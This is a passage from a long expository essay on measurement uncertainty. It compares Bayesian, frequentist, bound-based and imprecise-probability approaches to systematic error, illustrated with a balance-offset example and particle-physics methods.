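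Some opponents rejected the Bayesian approach itself. *Disentangling Classical and Bayesian Approaches to Uncertainty Analysis*, a note in the BIPM's archive, calls the move away from established and easily taught frequentist methods "ill-advised" and asks metrologists to insist on methods with proven long-run performance. The complaints about cost and small samples, by contrast, do not challenge the idea of treating measurement as a revision of beliefs. The draft added the variances for the scatter and the offset, as the GUM did. Many laboratories were upset by the consequence of one particular prior for *σ*, which a Bayesian is free to replace.

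JCGM's *Minutes of the meeting held on Monday 15 May 2017* (2017) record Bich's account of the failure. The draft had been "negatively received", the group felt that it had lost credibility, and it had not explained well enough why users should change how they evaluate uncertainty. Users had also asked for "grandfathering", meaning that the old GUM should remain valid alongside anything new. The committee supported this and agreed in principle to the present suite of documents, which includes the 1993 text.

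The inconsistency that prompted the revision therefore remains, but it is now officially accepted. According to *Expression of uncertainty in measurement*, a progress report on the group's work, the documents have equal status and different choices in evaluating uncertainty are welcome. JCGM's committee draft of GUM-5, the collection of examples, calibrates a torque-measuring system with both the law of propagation and a Bayesian analysis, and compares the two. A laboratory that weighs an object three times can still report a standard uncertainty of 0.67 mg under the original GUM, but the standard formula of Supplement 1 gives no standard uncertainty for the same data.

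## The case for judging uncertainty statements by how often they are right

People who buy a calibration cannot inspect the laboratory's beliefs, but they can ask how often its intervals contain the true value. Frequentist metrologists think this is the question that matters. They judge every method by this rate, which statisticians call coverage, whatever theory of probability lies behind the method.

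### What users do with an uncertainty

*Disentangling Classical and Bayesian Approaches to Uncertainty Analysis*, by Robin Willink and Rod White of New Zealand, starts from how people use uncertainties. A manufacturer sells biscuits in packets marked 200 g, and regulations limit how many packets may be slightly underweight. Because the scale on the production line makes errors, the manufacturer rejects any packet whose reading does not exceed 200 g by a margin, called a guard band. If the stated uncertainty of the scale is too small, the guard band is too narrow and the manufacturer risks prosecution. If it is too large, the manufacturer gives away extra biscuits in every packet. Willink and White think almost every use of an uncertainty involves a compromise like this, which works only if the stated uncertainty matches the scale's actual errors.

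They therefore want a 95 percent interval to contain the true value on at least 95 percent of occasions and to be as narrow as that allows. An interval that contains the true value too often is also faulty, because it is wider than it needs to be. They quote a 1950 remark by the statistician W. L. Stevens that "it is a statistician's duty to be wrong the stated proportion of times".

The success rate can cover measurements of different quantities, not just repetitions of one measurement. A laboratory may measure a mass on Monday and a resistance on Tuesday. If each procedure has a 95 percent chance of producing an interval that contains the true value, and the jobs are independent, about 95 percent of the laboratory's intervals will be right over many measurements.

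Willink and White accept calling a probability a degree of belief, since a frequentist also believes to degree 1/6 that the next throw of a fair die will be a four. They think the real disagreement is about which statements can have a probability. They allow a probability only where repetition could test it, which rules out probabilities for statements about the value of a physical constant.

### One balance or many

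The GUM's interval for the balance is the result ±1.22 mg. If the offset is at its upper bound of +1 mg, the averages centre on a value 1 mg too high, and the interval misses the true mass whenever scatter adds more than about 0.22 mg. That is a little more than one standard deviation of the average, so the interval contains the true mass about 87 percent of the time. With no offset, a miss would require scatter of more than six standard deviations, which practically never happens.

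The table also covers the narrower interval of ±1.06 mg, which has a probability of 95 percent if the offset has a rectangular distribution. The scatter is assumed to be known throughout.

| Offset of the balance | Success rate of ±1.22 mg | Success rate of ±1.06 mg |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.8 mg | 99% | 91% |
| 0.9 mg | 95% | 80% |
| 1 mg | 87% | 62% |
| Spread evenly from −1 to +1 mg | 99% | 95% |

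Each of the first four rows describes one balance that a laboratory uses again and again. The last row describes a population of balances, and few laboratories would see that rate in their own work. For the ±1.22 mg interval, about two thirds of all misses come from the tenth of balances with offsets within 0.1 mg of a bound. The errors of a badly offset balance also tend to go in the same direction. If it reads 1 mg high, practically every mass it reports is too large.

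This complicates the biscuit example. Suppose a scale has negligible scatter but may be off by up to 1 g either way, and the manufacturer fills each packet until the scale shows 200.9 g. A packet is underweight only if the scale reads more than 0.9 g high, which is true of 5 percent of scales if their offsets are evenly spread. One manufacturer in twenty then sells only underweight packets, and the rest sell none. The average success rate is 95 percent, but an inspector is unlikely to accept that as a defence from a manufacturer whose packets are all underweight.

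Anyone who judges intervals by their success rate has to say which occasions count. A strict frequentist could demand a 95 percent success rate for every offset within the bounds. For the balance, that requires an interval of ±1.31 mg, which would almost never be wrong for most laboratories and so would be wider than they need.

### Simulated measurements

Nobody knows whether the interval from a real measurement contains the true value, but in a simulation the programmer chooses that value. The computer generates many data sets with errors of a known kind, calculates an interval from each and counts how many contain the chosen value. The Monte Carlo method of Supplement 1 keeps the data fixed, so it does not measure how often intervals contain the true value.

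The metrologist Blair Hall tested Supplement 1 in this way in 2008 and 2009. Hall's example comes from radio-frequency work, where a reflection coefficient has two components and the user wants its magnitude, the square root of the sum of their squares. Manufacturers try to make this magnitude as close to zero as they can. Willink and White report that when both components were close to zero, the 95 percent interval missed the true magnitude every time.

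This result occurs because Supplement 1 gives each component a normal distribution centred on its measured value, then leaves the lowest 2.5 percent of the resulting magnitudes out of its interval. Magnitudes cannot be negative, so the interval starts above zero. Its lower limit is smallest when both measured values are zero, and even then it is about 0.225 times the standard uncertainty of a component. The interval therefore never contains a true magnitude smaller than that.

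Willink and White also report a success rate below 90 percent for the sum of two squares when both quantities are 10 and both standard deviations are 3. This appears to be a slip, because the rate in that case works out to about 95 percent. It falls below 90 percent only when the magnitude is smaller than about one standard deviation.

Small samples produce the opposite fault. Suppose a result depends on many quantities, each an average of four readings. Supplement 1 multiplies each standard uncertainty by √3, so its interval is 1.7 times as wide as the classical one. The classical interval is right 95 percent of the time, so the wider one is right about 99.9 percent of the time. Supplement 2, which covers several measurands at once, more strangely makes the uncertainty of one quantity depend on how many others are measured with it. If a laboratory takes six simultaneous readings of voltage,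 current and phase, the standard uncertainty of the voltage is √5 times the GUM's figure. With the same voltage readings alone, Supplement 1 would multiply it by only √(5/3).

These results are strong evidence against particular methods in the supplements, most of which depend on priors meant to carry no information. They don't show that every Bayesian interval performs badly. The older method doesn't always meet Willink and White's standard either, since the GUM's factor of 2 gives an average success rate of 99 percent for the balance instead of the intended 95 or so.

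### The offset as a draw

A frequentist who wants to combine a fixed offset with random scatter needs to treat the offset as one draw from a population. Willink and White find this idea in the full report of the 1980 working group that issued Recommendation INC-1. The report says that experimenters make, at least implicitly, an assumption about "the underlying population", which Willink and White take to mean the population of errors from which the error in the measurement was drawn.

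On this reading, the measurand never has a distribution. A Type B standard uncertainty describes the errors that the measurement might have had. If someone repeatedly picks a balance at random and takes ten readings on it, both the offset and the scatter vary, so the variances that the GUM adds together are ordinary frequency variances. Willink and White want the GUM revised along these lines.

Willink, in *Measurement Uncertainty and Probability* (2013), develops the idea under the name "extended classical" statistics, because standard classical theory does not include it. Willink asks what "95 percent" should mean to the person for whom the measurement is made, and allows the number to be approximate but not its meaning. One of Willink's answers is an interval with the right "average confidence". ISO's *Three statistical approaches for the assessment and interpretation of measurement uncertainty*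 (2012) describes a similar adaptation of frequentist methods. It treats quantities that the laboratory has estimated from data as unknown constants and assigns distributions to quantities that rest on expert judgement. The interval must reach its stated success rate after averaging over those distributions.

Sometimes the population of errors is real. Colclough's *Two Theories of Experimental Error* (1987) gives the example of a barometer with a fixed zero error, which the laboratory sampled from a population when it bought the instrument. Zero errors might stay within ±30 Pa for British barometers as a whole and within ±10 Pa for one design. Colclough lets the experimenter use the narrower range, provided the purchase really did sample from that design.

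But the offsets in a real population of balances need not average zero. If a factory's balances all had offsets spread evenly between +0.5 and +1 mg, they would still meet the specification of ±1 mg, but the ±1.06 mg interval would be right only 90 percent of the time. A laboratory that knows only the bounds cannot rule this out.

An error in the theory behind a method is the same for every user, but someone could still imagine it as drawn from a population containing the systematic errors of all experiments, rescaled to fit the bounds on this error. Colclough objects that this describes a different experiment, in which each repetition begins by drawing a new error, while in the actual experiment the error stays the same in every repetition.

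Someone could check the average success rate if the maker has records of its balances' offsets. But when the population is imaginary, its shape comes from the analyst's judgement, just as a Bayesian prior does. The shape of a real population doesn't depend on anyone's preference, so the 1980 report in effect concedes this point when it leaves the choice between a Gaussian and a rectangular population to the experimenter's "personal preference".

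### Offsets in particle physics

Particle physicists mostly use frequentist statistics, and systematic uncertainties already dominate many results from the Large Hadron Collider. *Statistical Models with Uncertain Error Parameters* (Cowan, 2018) describes one of their most widely used methods, which treats the unknown offset as an extra parameter in the model and uses a control measurement to limit its possible values.

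For the balance, the control measurement could be a calibration against a reference weight. Let *y* be the average of the readings on the object, with standard deviation *σ*, and let *u* be the calibration's estimate of the offset *δ*, with standard deviation *σᵤ*. For any proposed mass *m*, the total misfit to the two measurements is

(*y* − *m* − *δ*)²/*σ*² + (*u* − *δ*)²/*σᵤ*²

The physicist chooses the offset that makes the misfit smallest. That offset is *u* plus a fraction *σᵤ*²/(*σ*² + *σᵤ*²) of the difference *y* − *m* − *u*. Putting it back into the formula gives

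(*y* − *m* − *u*)²/(*σ*² + *σᵤ*²)

The two variances add, as in the GUM, even though the offset has no distribution. The calibration's estimate *u* varies, because a second calibration would give a slightly different value. If both errors are normally distributed with known standard deviations, the interval around *y* − *u* contains the true value at its stated rate, whatever this balance's offset is. The frequentist method therefore gives the owner of a single balance a success rate for that balance, which an average over many balances could not, though this leaves out any error in the reference weight.

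Many control measurements, however, exist "only in an idealized sense", in Cowan's words. The offset may come from a term in a theoretical series that nobody has calculated. The physicist's best guess for the term is zero, and its standard deviation comes from a recipe, such as varying an arbitrary scale in the calculation. Mathematically, the guess is a quantity that would fluctuate if the experiment were repeated, but in practice the physicist would presumably guess zero again. The success rate would then depend on the fixed error, as it does for the balance.

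In 1992 Robert Cousins and Virgil Highland proposed a hybrid method for experiments that count rare events. Hill's *Comment on "Including Systematic Uncertainties in Confidence Interval Construction for Poisson Statistics"* describes the method as averaging over a prior for the detector's efficiency but treating the signal strength classically. Suppose an experiment with no background records no events. If a perfect detector would record *μ* events on average, its chance of recording none is e^−*μ*. This falls to 10 percent at *μ* = 2.30, which is therefore the 90 percent upper limit. If the physicists know the efficiency relative to that detector only as 1 ± 0.2, averaging the chance of recording no events over a normal prior raises the limit to 2.42.

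The hybrid needs a suitable definition of success. *Coverage Of Confidence Intervals For Poisson Statistics In Presence Of Systematic Uncertainties* proposes counting over "similar" experiments, whose efficiencies and backgrounds vary, instead of identical ones. This is the same approach as averaging over a population of balances. The schools can also give the same numerical results. *Equivalence between hybrid CLs and bayesian methods for limit setting* (2014) proves that a related kind of hybrid limit equals the Bayesian limit with a flat prior for the signal, even when the expected background is uncertain.

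Physicists who want to avoid priors have other options. *On Bayesian Treatment of Systematic Uncertainties in Confidence Interval Calculation* notes that the success rate of the fully frequentist method, which uses the offset that best fits the data, falls short of its target by a small, mostly negligible amount. *Ordering Algorithms and Confidence Intervals in the Presence of Nuisance Parameters* offers another frequentist method that works even when the systematic uncertainty is given only as a range, like the balance maker's ±1 mg.

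### Uncertain systematic uncertainties

The standard deviation of a systematic error is often a rough estimate. For theoretical errors, Cowan thinks values differing by 50 percent, or even by a factor of two, may be equally reasonable. Cowan's model therefore treats the physicist's figure as an estimate of an unknown standard deviation, with a relative uncertainty *r*. The squared estimate follows a gamma distribution, as the variance of a sample of normally distributed readings would. The control measurement's error, divided by its estimated standard deviation, then has a t-distribution with 1/(2*r*²) degrees of freedom.

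This is the GUM's formula for the degrees of freedom of a Type B evaluation. It makes more sense for a frequentist than for someone describing a belief, because a frequentist takes the standard deviation to belong to a population of errors, so an estimate of it can be wrong. But that population may again be imaginary. *Implementing Errors on Errors* (2025), which compares Cowan's approach with a Bayesian one, describes the repetitions behind the estimate as "virtual".

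The model changes how physicists average results that disagree. In one of Cowan's examples, four measurements lie close to 10 and a fifth is 20, each with a statistical and a systematic standard deviation of 1. The ordinary method gives 12.00 ± 0.63, and its uncertainty would be the same if all five agreed. If each systematic standard deviation is itself uncertain by 20 percent, the result is 10.75 ± 0.78, because the outlier has less influence and the disagreement widens the interval. Enlarging every systematic uncertainty by 20 percent instead gives 12.00 ± 0.70, which is a wider interval around the same average.

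Cowan also tests how often the method's intervals are right, using simulated averages of two measurements. The intervals should be right 68.3 percent of the time. When *r* is 0.5, intervals taken directly from the likelihood are right 63.1 percent of the time, and those from a more laborious construction are right 66.7 percent of the time. When *r* is 1, the rates drop to 56.4 and 61.7 percent.

*Correlated Systematic Uncertainties and Errors-on-Errors in Measurement Combinations* (Canonero and Cowan, 2024) applies an extended version to 15 measurements of the top quark's mass by the ATLAS and CMS experiments. The ordinary combination gives a mass of 172.51 ± 0.33 GeV. If the largest systematic uncertainty is itself uncertain by about 50 percent, the interval widens by about 10 percent and the central value moves by less than 0.1 GeV. The combination is fairly robust, at least when only one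 source is in doubt at a time.

Adding an invented measurement of 174.5 GeV, with a statistical uncertainty of 0.4 GeV and a systematic uncertainty of 0.5 GeV, changes the ordinary method's average to 172.91 ± 0.29 GeV. This is more precise than before, even though the new value disagrees with the others. When the new systematic uncertainty is itself uncertain, the average moves back towards its old value and the interval widens by up to 25 percent.

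### The Bayesian reply

Bayesians answer that we cannot use a long-run success rate to decide what to believe about a particular measurement. Suppose a balance's readings are equally likely to fall anywhere within 1 mg of the true mass. A technician takes two independent readings and reports the interval between them. The interval contains the mass whenever one reading is too high and the other too low, which happens 50 percent of the time. But if the readings are 1.5 mg apart, they must lie on opposite sides of the mass, so the interval is certain to contain it. If they are only 0.1 mg apart, the chance is about 5 percent. The 50 percent figure is correct in the long run, but it would mislead anyone who has seen the readings. With a flat prior for the mass, Bayes' theorem gives the appropriate probability in each case.

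A frequentist can fix this by counting only pairs of readings with the same gap, and Willink recommends "conditional confidence" intervals among other methods. The frequentist must then decide which features of the data matter. The fix also doesn't help with the balance's offset, because the readings contain no information about it.

Bayesians can also claim good success rates. Suppose a computer repeatedly draws an offset and a mass from the laboratory's priors and then generates readings. Among all the runs that give the same readings, a 95 percent Bayesian interval contains the true mass in 95 percent of them, because that is what the posterior probability means. This is true for every possible set of readings, so it is also true across all the runs. The 62 percent success rate for an offset of 1 mg is consistent with this, because higher rates at smaller offsets bring the average up to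 95 percent.

The guarantee depends on the prior. In Hall's example, the flat priors for the two components make a magnitude near zero extremely rare, so failures at such magnitudes hardly affect the average. But a laboratory that tests devices designed to reflect almost nothing will meet these magnitudes every day. The simulation shows that the prior contradicts what the laboratory knows, and a Bayesian can replace it with one that accounts for the manufacturers' aim of low reflection.

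A simulation of the offset can show only what would follow if the programmer's assumptions about the balances were true. Someone would have to check many balances against more accurate ones to find out whether real offsets are spread evenly between the bounds.

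## The case for keeping bounds separate from random variation

A laboratory that does not assign a distribution to its balance's offset can report a standard deviation for the scatter and a separate bound for the offset, as many did before the GUM. Campion, Burns and Williams of Britain's National Physical Laboratory wrote this practice up as a code in 1973, and Colclough, who worked at the same laboratory, later reprinted its main rules. Under the code, the experimenter estimates a maximum value for each systematic error, keeps random and systematic uncertainties separate throughout the calculation, and reports the corrected average, the random uncertainty and the systematic uncertainty. The code discourages combining the two uncertainties into a single figure, but allows it if the experimenter also reports them separately and explains how they were combined.

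If the scatter were stated as two standard deviations, the balance's certificate would give 2.4 mg above 100 g, with uncertainties of ±0.38 mg random and ±1 mg systematic. A customer who wanted one figure would get the sum, ±1.38 mg, compared with the GUM's ±1.22 mg. The US National Bureau of Standards, in its collection of advice *Expression of the Uncertainties of Final Measurement Results* (1983), preferred three standard deviations, which would make the sum ±1.57 mg.

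### Why a bound is not a standard deviation

The Bureau's advice came largely from its statistician Churchill Eisenhart. *Realistic Evaluation of the Precision and Accuracy of Instrument Calibration Systems* (Eisenhart, 1963) compares two measurement processes. The first has a fixed error of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.25, and the second has no fixed error and a standard deviation of 1. The average squared error is 1 for both, so a rule that adds squares rates them as equal. But the first process errs by more than 1.72 only about once in 700 measurements, and the second about once in 12. Eisenhart considered the first more accurate for most purposes. Someone who needs errors below 0.5 would disagree, because the first process achieves that 3 percent of the time and the second 38 percent. To choose between them, a user needs to know both the fixed error and the standard deviation.

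Separate figures also help people who combine results. Eisenhart's colleague Harry Ku pointed out in 1968 that a user can always combine the components of an uncertainty but can never recover them from a single number. With separate figures and a note that two calibrations share an offset, a customer who buys both weights can see that the ±1 mg for that offset doubles in their total and cancels in their difference.

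Colclough argues that bounds on constant errors should be added directly. Everyone agrees that constant errors themselves add: if one is +0.5 mg and another is +0.3 mg, the result is 0.8 mg too high. If we know only that each error lies within ±*a*, the total could be as large as 2*a*. Treating the bounds as limits of normal distributions and taking the square root of the sum of their squares gives only ±1.41*a*. If both errors are close to +*a*, the total will be outside that range in every repetition of the experiment. Experimenters may feel that this would be unusually bad luck, but Colclough replies that nobody betting on several particular dice, each loaded in some unknown way, would assume that the loadings average out. That assumption would be reasonable only if the dice had been picked at random from a population whose loadings average out.

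To include the scatter, Colclough uses two worst cases. For the balance, these are normal distributions of errors with the same spread, one centred on +1 mg and the other on −1 mg. The upper limit leaves 2.5 percent of the first distribution above it, and the lower limit leaves 2.5 percent of the second below it, which gives ±1.37 mg. On any balance that meets its specification, this interval contains the true mass at least 97.5 percent of the time, while the GUM's interval can contain it as little as 87 percent of the time.

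Colclough wanted to put bounds only on the part of an error that nobody has sampled. Many experimenters treated the whole error in a borrowed figure, such as another laboratory's result, as systematic, because it stays the same however often they repeat their own work. Colclough thought this was a mistake, because a random error in someone else's result is still random. If a stranger makes one of a hundred throws of a die, nobody calculates separate maximum limits for that throw. In the same way, the borrower can add the variance of the random error to the other variances.

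Eisenhart was less strict about combining several bounds, as his chequebook example shows. A man has 20 cheques outstanding. To save time, he adds up only the dollars, then adds 50 cents per cheque for the missing cents. Each cheque is now wrong by at most 50 cents, so his total is certainly within $10 of the true one. If every error is the full 50 cents and its sign is random, his total is within $7.00 with 95 percent probability. If the errors have rectangular distributions, the 95 percent limit is $2.53.

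Eisenhart remarked that probability does not strictly apply, because each rounding error is a fixed number. He would still advise the man to look for a mistake if the bank's figure differed by more than $2.53. For many systematic errors of similar size, he thought the rectangular method "probably a wee bit conservative" but safe. However, he ruled out merging the resulting bound with the standard deviation of the scatter. This position is awkward, because anyone who accepts rectangular distributions for the bounds has already taken the step that the GUM requires.

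### Unknown errors that seem to cancel

After the GUM appeared, risk analysts developed a different argument for keeping bounds separate. In *Different methods are needed to propagate ignorance and variability*, Ferson and Ginzburg (1996) distinguish variability from partial ignorance, which includes systematic measurement error. They object that the usual simulations often need unjustified assumptions to handle both. The main worry is that unknown errors appear to cancel when an analyst treats ignorance as variation.

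Suppose a laboratory weighs twelve objects, each on a different balance, and adds up the masses. Each balance has an offset somewhere between −1 and +1 mg, so, ignoring scatter, the total could be wrong by as much as 12 mg. If the laboratory gives each offset an independent rectangular distribution, each has a variance of 1/3 mg². The variances sum to 4 mg², so the standard deviation of the total is 2 mg. With a coverage factor of 2, the laboratory reports ±4 mg. Under the same assumptions, the chance that the total is wrong by more than 6 mg is about 1 in 500, and the chance of an error over 10 mg is about 1 in 240 million.

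The laboratory has no basis for this confidence, since it still knows only the twelve pairs of bounds it started with. Most of the narrowing comes from assuming that the offsets are independent and centred on zero, not from using rectangular distributions. Even if a coin toss put each offset at its upper or lower bound, the standard deviation would be 3.5 mg and the laboratory would report ±7 mg, still far short of ±12 mg. If one factory had set all twelve balances high, the offsets would add up instead of cancelling.

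Ferson (1996), in *What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do*, posed a smaller problem to an email list for risk analysts. Ferson asked what can be said about the product of two numbers if one is between 0.2 and 0.4, the other is between 0.3 and 0.5, and nothing else is known about them. About two thirds of the 55 people who replied said that the product lies between 0.06 and 0.2. Almost a third wanted to use probability, mostly by drawing both numbers from rectangular distributions. That method assigns a probability of just over 1 percent to the top tenth of the range, above 0.186. Ferson objects that nothing in the problem justifies concentrating probability in the middle of the range.

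Ferson also concedes that a rectangular distribution "may be reasonable" when the aim is to represent a single underlying number. His objection concerns risk analysis, where the answer has to be a frequency, such as how often a dose will exceed a safe limit. An offset is a single underlying number, so a defender of the GUM could accept most of Ferson's argument, but would still have to justify treating the twelve offsets as independent.

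The problem also arises in ecology, where analysts often use second-order simulation to estimate a population's risk of decline. An outer loop draws the fixed unknowns from distributions, and an inner loop simulates year-to-year variation. *Interval Monte Carlo as an Alternative to Second-Order Sampling* compares this with a method that keeps the unknowns as intervals, and finds that second-order simulation can underestimate the upper bound on the risk when there are many unknowns. A simulation that draws many unknowns independently will rarely draw bad values for all of them at once.

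### Intervals and probability boxes

Interval arithmetic is the simplest way to calculate with bounds. The sum of two intervals runs from the sum of their lower ends to the sum of their upper ends. *Uncertainty*, a set of slides for a US biosecurity board (Ferson, 2014), gives the example [2, 4] + [3, 5] = [5, 9]. The difference runs from the first interval's lower end minus the second's upper end to the first's upper end minus the second's lower end. The product runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products of the ends. For the balance, an average of 2.4 mg minus an offset in [−1, 1] gives a mass between 1.4 and 3.4 mg above 100 g, before allowing for scatter.

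Interval arithmetic can give bounds that are too wide when the same unknown appears twice. Suppose two objects both read 2.4 mg above 100 g on the same balance. Subtracting one object's interval, [1.4, 3.4] mg, from the other's identical interval gives [−2, 2] mg, although the shared offset cancels and the difference is zero apart from scatter. To avoid this, the analyst has to cancel the offset in the algebra before putting in the numbers.

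The method also has no good way to handle scatter, because a normal distribution has no end points. A probability box combines the two kinds of uncertainty. It consists of a lower and an upper limit on the probability of every possible error, and for the balance it takes three steps:

- Fix the offset at −1 mg. The error of the average then has a normal distribution centred on −1 mg with a standard deviation of 0.19 mg.
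- Do the same with the offset at +1 mg.
- For any given error, work out the probability of exceeding it in both cases. Every other offset gives a probability between the two.

| Average too high by more than | Lowest probability | Highest probability | With a rectangular distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 mg | practically 0 | over 99% | 25% |
| 1 mg | practically 0 | 50% | 4% |
| 1.22 mg | practically 0 | about 13% | 0.6% |
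| 1.38 mg | practically 0 | 2% | under 0.1% |

The rectangular distribution gives one figure for each row, and the box gives a range that includes it. The ranges are wide because the laboratory knows little about the offset, and each would shrink to one figure if the laboratory learned the offset exactly.

In one of Ferson's examples, an analyst multiplies a number between 0.2 and 0.3 by a varying quantity whose median is 5. If the analyst gives the first number a rectangular distribution, the simulated chance of a product below 1 is about 15 percent. But if the first number is actually 0.2, the median of the product is 1, so the chance is 50 percent.

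Boxes can also allow for unknown dependence. If event *E* has probability 0.3 and event *F* has probability 0.4, the probability that both happen is 0.12 if they are independent. Without that assumption, it can be anything from 0, if they exclude each other, to 0.3, if *F* happens whenever *E* does. The same reasoning applies to whole distributions. Ferson multiplies two varying quantities with known distributions and asks how often the product exceeds 14. It does so 6.5 percent of the time if the quantities are independent, and anywhere from 0 to 25 percent of the time if their dependence is unknown. Trying every correlation coefficient from −1 to +1 does not generally recover the full range, because correlation measures only one kind of dependence.

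### Belief functions and random-fuzzy variables

The statistician Arthur Dempster and the mathematician Glenn Shafer developed a theory in the 1960s and 1970s that assigns probability to sets of values. Suppose a service engineer remembers that the laboratory's balance read high, and the staff trust this memory to degree 0.6. The staff assign 0.6 to the interval from 0 to +1 mg and the remaining 0.4 to the maker's whole range, from −1 to +1 mg, because if the engineer is mistaken they know only the specification.

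The belief in a statement is the total weight of the sets that guarantee it, and its plausibility is the total weight of the sets that allow it. The statement that the offset is zero or higher has belief 0.6 and plausibility 1. The statement that it is negative has belief 0 and plausibility 0.4. The two beliefs add up to 0.6 because the other 0.4 guarantees neither statement. Without the engineer, all the weight would be on the maker's range, so the statement that the offset is above 0.5 mg would have belief 0 and plausibility 1.

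For the balance, this theory gives the same result as the probability box. If we cut the distribution of the scatter into 100 slices with probability 0.01 each and add the interval from −1 to +1 mg to every slice, we get 100 intervals. None of them lies wholly above 1.22 mg, but about 13 reach above it. The claim that the average is more than 1.22 mg too high therefore has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of about 0.13.

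Dempster also gave a rule for combining sources. Suppose a second engineer, whom the staff trust to degree 0.5, remembers an offset between −1 and −0.2 mg. The rule multiplies the weights and assigns each product to the values that both sources allow. No value fits both engineers' memories, so the rule drops their product, 0.3, and scales up the rest, leaving 0.43 on a positive offset, 0.29 on the second engineer's range and 0.29 on the maker's. This treats the engineers as independent, so an analyst who uses belief functions to avoid assuming that offsets are independent may still end up assuming independent sources. The rescaling also hides a serious conflict between the engineers.

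The Italian metrologists Alessandro Ferrero and Simona Salicone designed the random-fuzzy variable specifically for measurement. It replaces probabilities with possibilities, which run from 0 to 1 but need not add up to 1, so every offset value within the bounds can have a possibility of 1. A random-fuzzy variable is a stack of nested intervals, one for each level of possibility, and every interval has an inner part for systematic errors and an outer margin for random ones.

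For the balance, the inner part is ±1 mg at every level. The outer margin at a level α is the range that contains the scatter with probability 1 − α. At a level of 0.32, the margin is 0.19 mg and the whole interval is ±1.19 mg. At 0.05, the margin is 0.37 mg and the interval is ±1.37 mg, the same as Colclough's. Ferrero and Salicone's method automates the old practice of keeping two figures, because when someone combines several results, the inner parts add in full and the random margins partly cancel. If the laboratory weighs ten objects once each and adds up the masses, the inner part becomes ±10 mg, but the margin at 0.05 is 3.7 mg.

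### Lower and upper probabilities

The statistician Peter Walley set out the most general of these theories in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991). Like de Finetti, he starts from betting, but he drops the requirement that a person buy and sell a ticket at the same price. The lower probability of a statement is the highest price a person would pay for a ticket worth 1 if the statement is true. The upper probability is the lowest price at which they would sell one. If the technician would pay at most €40 for a ticket worth €100 if the offset is positive, and would sell it for no less than €60, their lower probability is 0.4 and their upper probability is 0.6.

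Under Walley's theory, the bets a person is willing to make still must not combine to guarantee a loss. The technician's prices of 0.2 for each of the two parts of the positive range and 0.5 for the whole meet this rule if they are only buying prices. A buying price of 0.3 for the whole would also meet it, but would break another of Walley's rules. Buying both parts gives the same payoff as buying the whole, so a technician who is willing to pay 0.4 for the two parts together should be willing to pay 0.4 for the whole.

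Prices that meet these rules correspond to a set of ordinary probability distributions. The lower probability of a statement is the smallest value that any distribution in the set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. A laboratory can therefore use whatever information it has. Suppose the technician will say only that an offset of a given size is as likely to be positive as negative, and that larger offsets are no more likely than smaller ones. The distributions that fit range from one with all its probability at zero to the rectangular distribution, so the standard deviation of the offset is between 0 and 0.58 mg, and the combined standard uncertainty is between 0.19 and 0.61 mg.

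The GUM's figure is the top of that range, so it is the cautious choice under these two assumptions. But if the technician allows any distribution within the bounds, including one with half its probability at each end, the offset's standard deviation can be as large as 1 mg, and the combined figure as large as 1.02 mg. The rectangular distribution is therefore cautious only if the technician can rule out offsets that cluster near the limits.

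Starting from complete ignorance makes it hard to learn from data. Suppose an inspector at the balance factory starts with every possible distribution for the fault rate and then finds 2 faulty balances among 20. Some of those distributions concentrate so heavily on a particular rate that 20 balances hardly change them, so the probability that the next balance is faulty can still be almost anything from 0 to 1. Walley's remedy is to start with a smaller set of distributions. After *k* faults in *n* balances, the probability then ranges from *k*/(*n* + *s*) to (*k* + *s*)/(*n* + *s*), where *s* controls how quickly the range narrows. With *s* = 1 the inspector's range is 9.5 to 14.3 percent, and with *s* = 2 it is 9.1 to 18.2 percent. Someone has to choose *s*, though the choice matters less as the inspector checks more balances. More readings never narrow the range for the balance's offset,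 however.

### The cost of using bounds

All these methods start from bounds, and bounds are rarely certain. Eisenhart observed that an experimenter can be practically sure an error lies within ridiculously wide limits, but such limits are of little help, and the experimenter becomes more uneasy as they get narrower. The National Bureau of Standards' 1980 postscript calls the whole process mostly subjective. If 1 in 100 balances fails its specification, the chance that at least one of twelve does is 11 percent, so even ±12 mg is not guaranteed.

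Colclough allows "credible" bounds in place of maximum possible ones. But someone who calls a bound credible has judged that an error outside it is improbable, without saying how improbable. A belief function can express this judgment in numbers, for example by placing 0.99 on the range ±1 mg and 0.01 on ±3 mg. The analyst must then put a number on the bound's reliability, and bounds were supposed to make such numbers unnecessary.

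Intervals also widen quickly. With *n* offsets of ±1 mg, the full sum grows as *n*, while twice the GUM's standard deviation grows as the square root of *n*. For a hundred offsets, the figures are ±100 mg and ±12 mg. According to the 1980 postscript, a person with five errors of similar size would have to be "very unlucky" for all five to have the same sign. That overstates the bad luck, since it happens once in 16 times if the signs are like coin tosses. The full sum is much less likely because all five errors must also be near their limits. With independent rectangular distributions, the total exceeds four fifths of the maximum about once in 1,900 times, but Colclough disputes the assumption of independence.

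Wide intervals can also hide problems that metrologists want to find, a more specific objection than the GUM's general case against "safe" values. Ku (1990), in *Uncertainty and Accuracy in Physical Measurements*, points out that national laboratories compare their results to discover differences. Suppose two laboratories weigh the same object on their own balances, with the usual scatter and bounds, and their results differ by 2.2 mg. If each reports an interval of ±1.38 mg, the intervals overlap and the results agree. By the GUM's method, the difference has a standard uncertainty of 0.86 mg, so 2.2 mg is outside the expanded uncertainty of ±1.72 mg and warrants investigation.

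Ku concludes that the two approaches suit different users. A calibration laboratory that issues a thousand certificates a year wants nearly all of its intervals to be right, so Ku favours the full sum there. He thinks a physicist measuring a constant of nature should use the GUM's approach, because the physicist wants to notice disagreements. He proposes calling the laboratory's result "uncertainty" and the physicist's "accuracy". But the same certificate can serve both purposes, and the laboratory that writes it does not know which one a reader will have.

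Calibration chains raise another difficulty for keeping the two separate. UKAS's *M3003 The expression of uncertainty and confidence in measurement* (2023), a guide from Britain's accreditation body, describes a thermometer that is calibrated against a better one, which is calibrated against a better one still, and so on up to a national institute. Each calibration adds its own uncertainty to the next. If every certificate gives one standard uncertainty, each laboratory can just add a variance, but if certificates give separate figures for bounds and random variation, each laboratory must pass on both and decide which parts of the earlier figures are still random.

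Widening is less of a problem in a chain of laboratories than in a sum of equal errors, because each laboratory is usually more accurate than the one below it. If every bound is a third of the one below it, adding the bounds in full gives a total at most 1.5 times the largest, while adding their squares and taking the square root gives about 1.06 times the largest. Two numbers would also fit on a certificate as easily as one. Probability boxes and belief functions are harder to pass on because they require a whole curve or a list of weighted intervals.

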